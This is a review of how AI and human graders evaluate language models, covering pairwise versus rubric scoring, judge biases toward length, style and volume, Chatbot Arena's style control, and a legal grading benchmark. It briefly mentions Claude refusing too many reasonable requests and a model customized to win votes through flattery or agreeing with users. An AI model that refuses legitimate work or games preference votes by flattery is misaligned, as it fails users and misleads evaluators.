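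Elo ratings based mostly on ties can't move far. If a model ties 85% of its pairs and wins the rest, counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 57.5%, or a lead of only 53 points. Such ratings would be hard to manipulate with an assertive tone, but they would also barely reflect a real improvement.

### Deceptive pairs and ordinary pairs

The four judges date from 2024 and gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning first. Instruction-following was the only criterion with checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to accuracy or logic. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They left out OpenAI's models because GPT models had written or modified many of the answers and had a strong position bias, and because the necessary probabilities weren't available.

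*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) fills some of these gaps with a parallel test of OpenAI models. The test used 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 deceptive pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, in which one answer follows the user's request and the other looks more impressive but doesn't. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels.

| Judge | Deceptive, absolute | Deceptive, comparison | Deceptive, comparison after reasoning | Ordinary, absolute | Ordinary, comparison |
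|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Every judge in the table did better with absolute scoring on deceptive pairs and with comparison on ordinary pairs, but the size of the differences varied. On deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16 points lower with comparison than with absolute scoring, while GPT-4o scored only 2 points lower, a difference of six pairs out of 319. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o scored 17 points higher with comparison. Comparison would be the better choice for a judge like GPT-4o unless deceptive answers were very common.

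The 17-point gap probably overstates the benefit. Absolute scoring used plain scores on MT-Bench, so ties hurt it there, whereas on the deceptive pairs it used probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie. Weighted scores might have closed part of the gap, as they did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

When these four judges reasoned before giving a verdict, their accuracy on deceptive pairs fell by 1 to 5 points. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that led to wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer, even though the judge then chose it. This fits GPT-4's treatment of factual errors in Wu and Aji's experiment.

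Reasoning about each answer separately worked better. In Jeong and colleagues' PREPAIR method, the judge writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and compares the answers. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, level with absolute scoring, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 36.1% to 54.2%. On ordinary pairs, it lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. The method needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, but the judge can reuse each analysis in later comparisons.

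### A bias that the scores don't show

The clearest sign that absolute scores can hide a bias comes from speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six AI judges of speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 80 synthetic recordings and changed only the volume. When one clip in a pair was 6 decibels louder, all five judges that could make comparisons favoured it. Its average win rate was 57.8%, equivalent to an advantage of about 55 Elo points.

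The absolute scores showed bias less consistently. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the two versions identical scores on the 1–5 scale but preferred the louder one in comparisons, so it evidently detected the difference and treated loudness as a sign of quality. Gemini's scores showed no significant difference either. An evaluator who checked these judges for bias with absolute scores alone would have wrongly concluded that they had none.

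Huo and colleagues found a similar pattern with wordier speech. In 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one fuller, the judges preferred the fuller sentence 70.7% of the time. Human listeners preferred it 54.7% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from an even split. These preferences correspond to Elo gaps of about 153 points for the judges and 33 for the listeners. Adding silence to the concise clip or repeating its words didn't make it win, so the judges weren't just rewarding length. The absolute scores showed no consistent advantage for the fuller sentences.

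But a prominent enough feature can sway absolute scores too. Four of the five judges that scored emotional recordings gave significantly different scores to happy, sad, angry and neutral readings of the same sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored happy and angry readings above neutral ones. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since human listeners also strongly preferred neutral speech to sad speech, but the listeners did not share the judges' slight preference for happy speech.

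If SQ-LLM gives both clips the same score, the volume can't affect which one wins, but a real improvement of similar size might not show either. Huo and colleagues recommend equalizing the volume before grading and, where possible, reporting results from both methods.

### Removing the feature before the comparison

Equalizing an irrelevant feature also works for text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models summarize 200 *Guardian* science articles and four AI judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the time. They then had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, which cut the average difference between winners and losers from about 13 words to about one. After that, the longer summary won about 57% of the time. As with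 Wu and Aji's short answers, some of the original preference for longer summaries may have been justified.

Work by Zarei and colleagues also suggests a way to get judges to use the tie option. When the judges had to choose one of two summaries, reversing the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Letting judges call a tie and having them reflect on each criterion before deciding reduced these and related inconsistencies by 44% to 65%. The researchers measured consistency rather than agreement with people, so it is unclear how many of the resulting ties were correct.

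The need for such corrections varies by judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred answers padded with extra text, while GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, correctly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found almost no preference for length in MT-Bench comparisons. It used only one prompt and one measure of length bias, and it warns against generalizing from the result. Still, a team can't assume that its judge has the same weaknesses as the Llama and Qwen models.

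*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) found nearly the opposite pattern in human graders, who gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when comparing two answers directly.

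## Chatbot Arena: correcting a public ranking for style

Zarei and colleagues made summaries equally long before the judges compared them. A public leaderboard can't do that, because it has to rank chatbots on the answers they give. The best-known one, Chatbot Arena, lets people vote on unaltered answers and then estimates how much of each model's rating comes from style.

The research group LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. Only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper describing the platform's methods, reports that the site had collected more than 240,000 votes and that they agreed well with expert ratings.

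### From game-by-game Elo to a joint fit

Chatbot Arena originally updated Elo ratings after each vote, so the ratings depended on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins five of their ten votes. If A wins the first five and B the last five, B finishes about 50 points ahead. Reversing the order puts A about 50 points ahead.

Boubdir and colleagues measured this effect by simulating 1,000 votes between two models and shuffling their order. When the better model won 60% of the votes, a single order gave fairly stable ratings. When it won close to 50%, a single order could put the wrong model ahead, and a high K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders made them stable.

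A joint Bradley-Terry fit avoids the problem. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that ratings updated after each game never converge to the models' true strengths, while a joint fit does, if those strengths exist.

Ratings that correctly predict the votes may not exist if voters' preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This could happen if, for example, A is more accurate than B, B is better organized than C, and C is friendlier than A. If the winner of each pair gets 60% of the votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split for every pair instead of the actual 60–40 split.

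Boubdir and colleagues warn that Elo can get the order of three models wrong. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, while A and C never met. With K set to 1, C ended 19 points above B. This isn't evidence of a cycle. The likely cause is slow updating, because B's losses to A lowered its rating and C's rating hadn't yet adjusted. The update formula predicts that C would lead B by about 15 points after 1,000 games per pair. With K at 16 and 100 reshuffles, the order was correct.

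In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistencies in the votes from 244,978 real Arena match-ups between 57 models. They took every set of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. Bradley-Terry kept it in 77% of cases and Elo in 68%. Some of the failures may come from cycles, but others are probably noise. The least-used model had only 954 match-ups, or about 17 per opponent if it met all the others, so a few votes could decide which model won a pairing. In a standard test for cycles, the inconsistencies were not statistically significant. This suggests that cycles aren't a major problem for the ranking as a whole, though they may still exist among a few particular models.

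Elo did better than the joint Bradley-Terry fit on one measure, predicting votes. When Daynauth and colleagues used part of the data to predict the remaining votes, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for Elo and 0.82 for Bradley-Terry. They attribute the gap to uneven numbers of match-ups, which led Bradley-Terry to overrate models with lopsided records. On a smaller dataset where every model had played about equally often, both scored 0.87.

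### How style control works

The Bradley-Terry model also has a practical advantage, which is that it can easily include other influences on a vote. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The formula becomes

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

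The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning, and the strengths are also on a logarithmic scale. Each z measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's. Each coefficient γ (gamma) measures how strongly that feature affects votes. Without the last four terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

To calculate each z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total:

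z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, because the same 20-token difference is much larger relative to short answers. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the coefficients are comparable.

The fit can separate length from strength because a model's answers vary in length. Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times, with these results:

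| Longer answer | Votes | A's win rate | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's, by one unit | 800 | 62% | 0.49 |
| B's, by one unit | 200 | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the strength gap plus the length coefficient must equal 0.49. In the second, the gap minus the coefficient must equal 0, so both are about 0.245. On the Elo scale, that strength gap gives A a lead of about 43 points, and A should win 56% of votes when the answers are equally long. A fit that ignored length would use only A's 59.6% share of all the votes and would give it a lead of 68 points. The other 25 points come from A writing the longer answer more often.

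The real fit estimates the strengths of all the models and the four style coefficients together. LMSYS also tried controlling for length alone and for formatting alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features included, one unit of extra length is worth about 43 Elo points, while one unit of extra lists is worth only 5. Lists look much more influential when the fit leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more of them. In general, when a fit omits a feature, it attributes some of that feature's effect to the features correlated with it.

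### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude models so low. The table shows how selected models' overall ranks changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
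| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length, even though length has the largest coefficient. A coefficient measures the effect of one unit of a feature, but the change in a model's rating also depends on how much its usual style differs from its opponents'. Ranks can also shift a lot when many models have similar ratings.

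Style was only one explanation for GPT-4o-mini's success. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes two patterns in its votes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet: GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, and Claude refused too many requests. Style control has no term for refusals, so any penalty for them stayed in Claude's rating. That seems right when the request was reasonable, because refusing it is a failure to help.

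### The leaderboard in 2026

The main text ranking now applies style control by default, according to the *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for the search ranking while it studied the difference. One set of style coefficients may therefore not suit every kind of question.

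Arena has also added terms for two other biases to the fit for its text, vision, search and document rankings. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into votes between two models. The team found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat.

Style control still makes a large difference. Models can be matched by price and number of votes across two published Arena rankings, the uncorrected list from late October and the main list, which controls for style, from mid-November. One OpenAI model ranked 170th on the uncorrected list and 80th on the main list, while a Xiaomi model fell from 140th to 178th. The three weeks between the lists explain little of this, because neither model's possible range of ranks on one list overlaps its range on the other. Arena calculates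 these ranges from the margins of error in all the models' ratings.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus are also on both lists, with the same vote totals, so the new votes don't directly involve them. Without style control, GPT-4o-mini leads by 24 points, 1286 to 1262. With it, Claude 3 Opus leads by 4, 1322 to 1318, which is effectively a tie. Style control moved the gap by 28 points, while the margin of error on each rating is only 3 or 4. Those margins cover random variation in the votes, but not uncertainty about whether the ranking should count style.

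The correction also narrows the gap between old and new models. The leading Google model is 264 points above Claude 3 Opus without style control and about 200 points above it with style control. Part of the newer models' apparent progress on the uncorrected list may therefore come from longer answers with more formatting.

### What the correction misses

Style control can remove the effect of only those features that someone has chosen to measure. Headers and bullet points are easy to count, but tone is harder to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a 2025 version, called sentiment control, that adds the number of emojis and the answer's sentiment, on five levels from very negative to very positive. Neither measure would identify a false claim made in a calm, confident tone, and confidence was one of the features that swayed the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' tests.

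Grammar is also difficult to correct for, because leading models rarely make grammar mistakes and so there are few votes from which to estimate a coefficient. A mistake could still decide a close vote, as it did for the invented grader, but correcting for that would also require a program that reliably finds mistakes.

Developers can also train a model to win votes in ways that no style-control feature measures. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies and add the publicly released version (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Style control would have removed any advantage the customized model gained from longer answers or extra lists, but not any it gained from charm, flattery or agreeing with the user.

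Style control can also err in the opposite direction, by removing credit for real quality. In the worked example, A did better when its answers were longer. Padding may have impressed voters, or the longer answers may have included a useful explanation. The votes would look the same in either case, and style control would take away the same 25 points. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, make the same point about positive sentiment, which may accompany better answers.

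An experiment could resolve this, but more votes can't. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials. If voters preferred a padded version of an answer to a concise one with the same content, the effect would clearly be a bias. Without such a test, the corrected rating is best read as an estimate of how a model would do against opponents whose answers have similar length and formatting, not as a pure measure of substance. Someone choosing a chatbot that customers will enjoy may reasonably prefer the uncorrected ranking, since they will see the lists and headers too.

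### Length control for AI judges

AI judges can also prefer longer answers, and researchers correct for this in much the same way. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

Its length term differs from Arena's. As LMSYS describes it, AlpacaEval divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a function that levels off at 1:

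length term = tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of differences)

A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995. Under this formula, a somewhat longer answer has an advantage, but a much longer one gains little more. The formula also treats 20 extra tokens the same in a short answer as in a long one, which Arena's doesn't. Neither choice is obviously right, and each could leave some length bias uncorrected if judges behave differently.

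In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) corrected for length, position and the judge's preference for models from its own company. They added terms for these biases to a Bradley-Terry model of GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, which they fitted jointly with GPT-4's absolute scores. The length coefficient was 0.163 (95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.268), or about 28 Elo points per standard deviation of length. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they disagreed on the order of about one pair in ten.

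The estimate for the judge's own company was larger, at 0.411 or about 71 Elo points, but less convincing. GPT-4 may have preferred GPT models because they were better, which is hard to distinguish from favouritism without other judges. The correction also raised the ratings of models from the judge's company, although removing a bias in their favour should have lowered them. Katoch and colleagues caution that correcting known biases is necessary but not sufficient, because the corrected rating may still not measure the quality that matters.

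### When style counted more than facts

The strongest early criticism of AI judges' preferences came from *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared those preferences with 19 existing benchmarks that have known right answers, covering world knowledge, safety and instruction-following, and found no correlation.

They also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 questions with an AI judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but only 0.51 and 0.40 with two benchmarks that use known answers. The human votes had higher correlations with those two benchmarks, at 0.65 and 0.68. With only eight models, however, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves.

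To find out what the judges were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues asked them to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across four judges, the models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores. The average was 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The judges gave all the ratings together, so a halo effect could have raised the style scores, and the correlations don't show that the judges considered only style.

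A second test avoids this problem because the researchers changed the answers directly. They took the answers of a small Llama-based model that scored well on Arena-Hard, made one type of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
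| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized sarcasm far more than a factual error, much as GPT-4 had penalized bad grammar in Wu and Aji's experiment. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the sarcastic version changed the tone of the whole answer while the wrong version changed a single fact. Compressing an answer can also remove useful information. Still, a 13% drop is small for getting an important fact wrong in every answer, and hard to defend in a benchmark people use to measure how helpful and honest a model is.

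These results are for judges from 2023 and 2024, and some newer ones show much less bias. GPT-5.5 had no significant preference for native-sounding wording in the test on conference papers, and 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* showed almost no preference for length. Neither study repeated Feuer and colleagues' comparison of sarcasm with factual errors, so it is unclear how current judges would weigh the two.

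Removing the known biases may not be enough to make AI judges' rankings match people's. Kargi and Salinas measured position, length and self-preference biases in their 2026 data, but these didn't explain why the judges rated weak models too low and strong ones too high. They also point out how much an Arena-Hard result depends on the choice of judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked second with a win rate of 79.0% under one judge, but eighth with 49.1% under another. The two win rates differ by about 236 Elo points, although their reported margins of error were only 2 and 2.5 percentage points.

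## Lawyers grading legal work by rubric and by comparison

Votes on Chatbot Arena can't show whether a longer answer was better, because nobody decided beforehand which answer ought to win. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set an expected ranking in advance by having an AI model write legal work at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then graded the work with rubrics and by pairwise comparison.

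### Setting the quality levels in advance

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. They included drafting questions for a first client interview and finding the weaknesses in a court motion. Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the outputs. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set them all to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions for each task at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

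They built in the levels to have a standard independent of both methods. If the lawyers' preferences had defined quality, comparison would have been accurate by definition, as rubric scoring would have been if rubric scores had defined it. However, the intended order is reliable only if the prompts produced the intended differences in quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred excellent work to good work in only 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67. Some "good" outputs may have been better than "excellent" ones, so even a perfect grader might not match the intended order every time.

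For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

### A huge gap in one measure and a modest one in another

The researchers first pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task into one ranking of the three levels. The mean rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics, so the rubric rankings matched that order only weakly on average.

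The gap between the two methods is much less striking in individual judgments. The higher-level output won 66.9% of direct comparisons and 54.2% when the winner was decided by rubric score. The difference of 12.7 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

The rank correlation exaggerates the gap partly because each task has only three levels. Without ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

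Pooled verdicts are also much more dependable than single ones. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each verdict independently had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, a majority of the 17 would favour it about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels (91%) in the intended order. But when two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, using different outputs, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time.

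A benchmark that has 17 lawyers judge each pair can reasonably use the 0.908 figure, but a law firm that asks one partner to choose between two drafts should expect a figure closer to 66.9%.

Averaging the lawyers' rubric scores helped little, putting only 51 of the 90 pairs in the intended order. Yang and colleagues point out that with more lawyers, the average settles on whatever the rubric measures. If that differs from the intended quality, more scores won't correct the difference.

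Lawyers with 4 to 7 years' experience preferred the higher-level output in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more did so in only 55.7%. This casts some doubt on the intended levels themselves, because one would expect the most experienced lawyers to be at least as good at recognising strong legal work. However, the senior group had only seven members, so the difference could be due to chance.

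### Ties without a ceiling

The lawyers' total rubric scores were spread widely over the available points, with no general clustering at the top, so saturation doesn't explain why comparison did better here. Comparison can therefore have an advantage even when graders haven't saturated the scale.

Individual criteria did produce many ties. Outputs from two different levels received the same number of points on a given criterion in about three-quarters of cases. That includes cases where both received zero, so these ties aren't necessarily at the top of the scale.

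The untied scores were also noisy. Excellent outputs received more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%, so a criterion that separated two outputs favoured the higher level only about 57% of the time. This is a much weaker signal than GPT-5's untied scores gave for chatbot answers. Some of the noise probably comes from differences in strictness between lawyers, since this check compared scores across lawyers. On the few outputs that several lawyers scored with the same rubric, their agreement was moderate (0.442, where 1 is perfect).

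The rubrics may also have measured too narrow a part of quality. In a sample of five rubrics with 84 criteria, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six intended qualities, and most of those matched completeness. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions a filing deadline, a memo that only mentions the deadline gets the same credit as one that explains how to meet it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers recognise qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgment without being able to list them in advance. They also suggest that comparing two documents is easier than scoring one by itself, and acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations. In *LegalBench2*, Guha (2026) takes a similar view of legal quality and bases a newer benchmark on the preferences of several lawyers, who may reasonably disagree about which answer is better.

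Nagl (2026) is more sceptical of the result in *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers. Nagl objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and that rubrics are good at detecting those differences. The review also describes a study of 205 student scripts from four US law-school exams. GPT-5's grades closely tracked the professors' when it had their rubrics, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubrics did no better.

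The November 2026 version of *JudgmentBench* partly answers the objection. Yang and colleagues generated new outputs with mixed profiles, such as good on some qualities and intermediate on others, and had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs by comparison and by rubric. The output with the higher average profile won 58% of the direct comparisons and had the higher rubric score in 45% of pairs, a gap similar to the one for the original outputs. But no lawyers graded the mixed outputs, and an AI model still wrote all of them to specified profiles. The student exams are better evidence about work that varies naturally, although the AI grader had a rubric under both methods in that test.

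### How much of the preference was for length

The lawyers may also have preferred the higher-level outputs because they were longer. To test this, the researchers repeated 300 comparisons with the outputs rewritten so that the lower-level one was longer. The higher-level output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now slightly preferred the lower-level work.

The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length:

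win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is the contribution of length and Q is the contribution of everything else. L is half the fall in the win rate, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

With length balanced, the model predicts a win rate of 57.0%, equivalent to a lead of about 49 Elo points, compared with about 150 before the reversal. This win rate is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the rubric figure is not corrected for length.

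The 66% depends on the assumption that reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and leaves Q unchanged. That may well be false, because a shorter version of an excellent memo may lose useful analysis and a longer version of a weaker memo may gain some. If the rewriting reduced the higher-level output's advantage in substance by 10 points, only 16.7 points of the fall would be due to length, L would be 8.3 points, and its share of the original advantage would drop to 41%.

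Length may also be part of quality here. Completeness was one of the six qualities in the prompt, and covering more risks, exceptions and deadlines takes more words. Padding is a fault in legal writing, but so is omitting a clause whose absence could cost the client money. Yang and colleagues accept that their test can't separate a bias towards length from a justified preference for fuller analysis. Regression-based corrections, such as Chatbot Arena's, have the same limitation.

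Similar evidence comes from law teaching. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 US contracts professors made 2,918 blind comparisons between answers by their peers and answers by AI models. The AI answers won about 75% of the time. Of seven text features, including clarity, structure and confidence of tone, only length had a significant positive association with winning.

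But the AI answers won more often than predicted from all seven features. This suggests that the professors were also responding to the content. It isn't conclusive, because the features were simple measures of wording and sentence structure and could have missed other aspects of style.

### The gap was larger for AI graders

Yang and colleagues also had eight AI models grade the original outputs by both methods. All eight matched the intended order more often by comparison than by rubric, and the gap between the two methods was wider for each model than for the lawyers. The table shows how often the lawyers and five of the models rated the higher-level output as better.

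| Grader | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8's 89.0% doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers. An earlier Claude model wrote the outputs, so the two models may have similar standards for "excellent" writing. A grader that strongly favours length would also do well on this test.

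GPT-5.4's rubric scores did worse than a coin flip, placing excellent work above intermediate work on only 37% of tasks. The rubrics award points for meeting criteria and deduct them for faults, and the deductions explain the result. From intermediate to excellent outputs, the average points awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the average deduction rose more, from 1.9 to 3.0, so the net score fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.3. When the researchers ignored the deductions, excellent work outscored intermediate work on 83% of tasks.

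GPT-5.4 had to count every occurrence of a fault, so a longer output had more chances to lose points. That could be a flaw in the rubrics, but the excellent outputs may also have contained more real mistakes that rubric grading caught and the comparisons missed. Agreement with the intended order doesn't show which explanation is right. Deductions mattered much less in the lawyers' scores, where ignoring them raised the same share only from 57% to 63%.

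### Does comparison save time?

The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score. These figures understate the time needed to compare a larger set of outputs, because three outputs make only three pairs, so each method needed three judgments per task. By the third comparison, the lawyer had also already read both documents. At the same speeds, comparing all 45 pairs of ten outputs would take about 86 minutes, while scoring each output once would take 47.

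Evaluators can compare fewer pairs. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and concluded that it is generally enough for each item to appear in 10 comparisons. Each comparison covers two items, so the total is five comparisons for every item in the set, or 9.6 minutes per item at the lawyers' speed. A lawyer could score each item twice with a rubric in the same time.

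Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017), in *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking*, randomly assigned judges to grade the same 35 texts by rubric or by comparison, and found that both methods took a similar amount of time to reach a stable ranking. In *JudgmentBench*, comparison reached a much better ranking in less time, but only for three levels of quality per task. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, caution that when school exams are graded by comparison, quicker judgments may not make up for having to judge each essay several times.

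The 4.7 minutes does not include the time spent writing the rubric. Nagl reports that experts spent about three hours on each item in one Chinese legal benchmark, including its rubric. That time is easier to justify when a team will use the rubric on hundreds of outputs.

Lawyers may also be less careful when they compare outputs quickly, since two minutes is very little time to check two legal documents against their sources. They preferred the higher-level output 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations, compared with 64.9% in the faster half.

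### What a rubric can explain

Yang and colleagues keep rubrics mainly because a rubric records which points an output covered, which it missed and where it lost marks, whereas a comparison records only which output won. They still consider rubrics a poor summary of overall quality. They suggest combining the methods, either by giving lawyers a rubric to guide their comparisons or by working out new criteria from the preferences lawyers express.

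The extra information was useful in their own experiment. Because the rubric scores were already broken down by criterion, they could trace GPT-5.4's reversed scores to deductions. To find out whether length had influenced the comparisons, they had to generate new outputs and collect 300 more judgments, and the answer is still ambiguous.

Nagl notes that German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade and requires an examiner to apply the same standards to every script in a task. Telling a student that another script won the comparison satisfies neither requirement. The student's rank would also change with the strength of the other candidates. Nagl therefore favours rubrics for exams, which let other people check the standard, how the examiner applied it and the final decision.

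A score that people can check may still be badly wrong. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge graded three AI-written rulings from a professional exam, using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The judge gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. Nagl recommends that rubrics specify in advance which errors are serious enough to fail an answer, although nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught these errors.

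## How much of a score comes from the grader: 350,000 judgments taken apart

In the legal experiment, GPT-5.4 picked the higher-level draft in 60% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in 89%, so the result depended heavily on the grader. Many AI benchmarks use only one grader, which makes it impossible to tell how much of a system's lead comes from its quality and how much from that grader's preferences. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to separate the two.

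### Splitting up the variation

The main experiment covered 42 systems, with each of 14 AI models run under three prompt set-ups. Nine AI graders each scored every answer three times from 0 to 5, using the same general rubric. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set Anand built from questions on which systems' scores had differed most in a trial.

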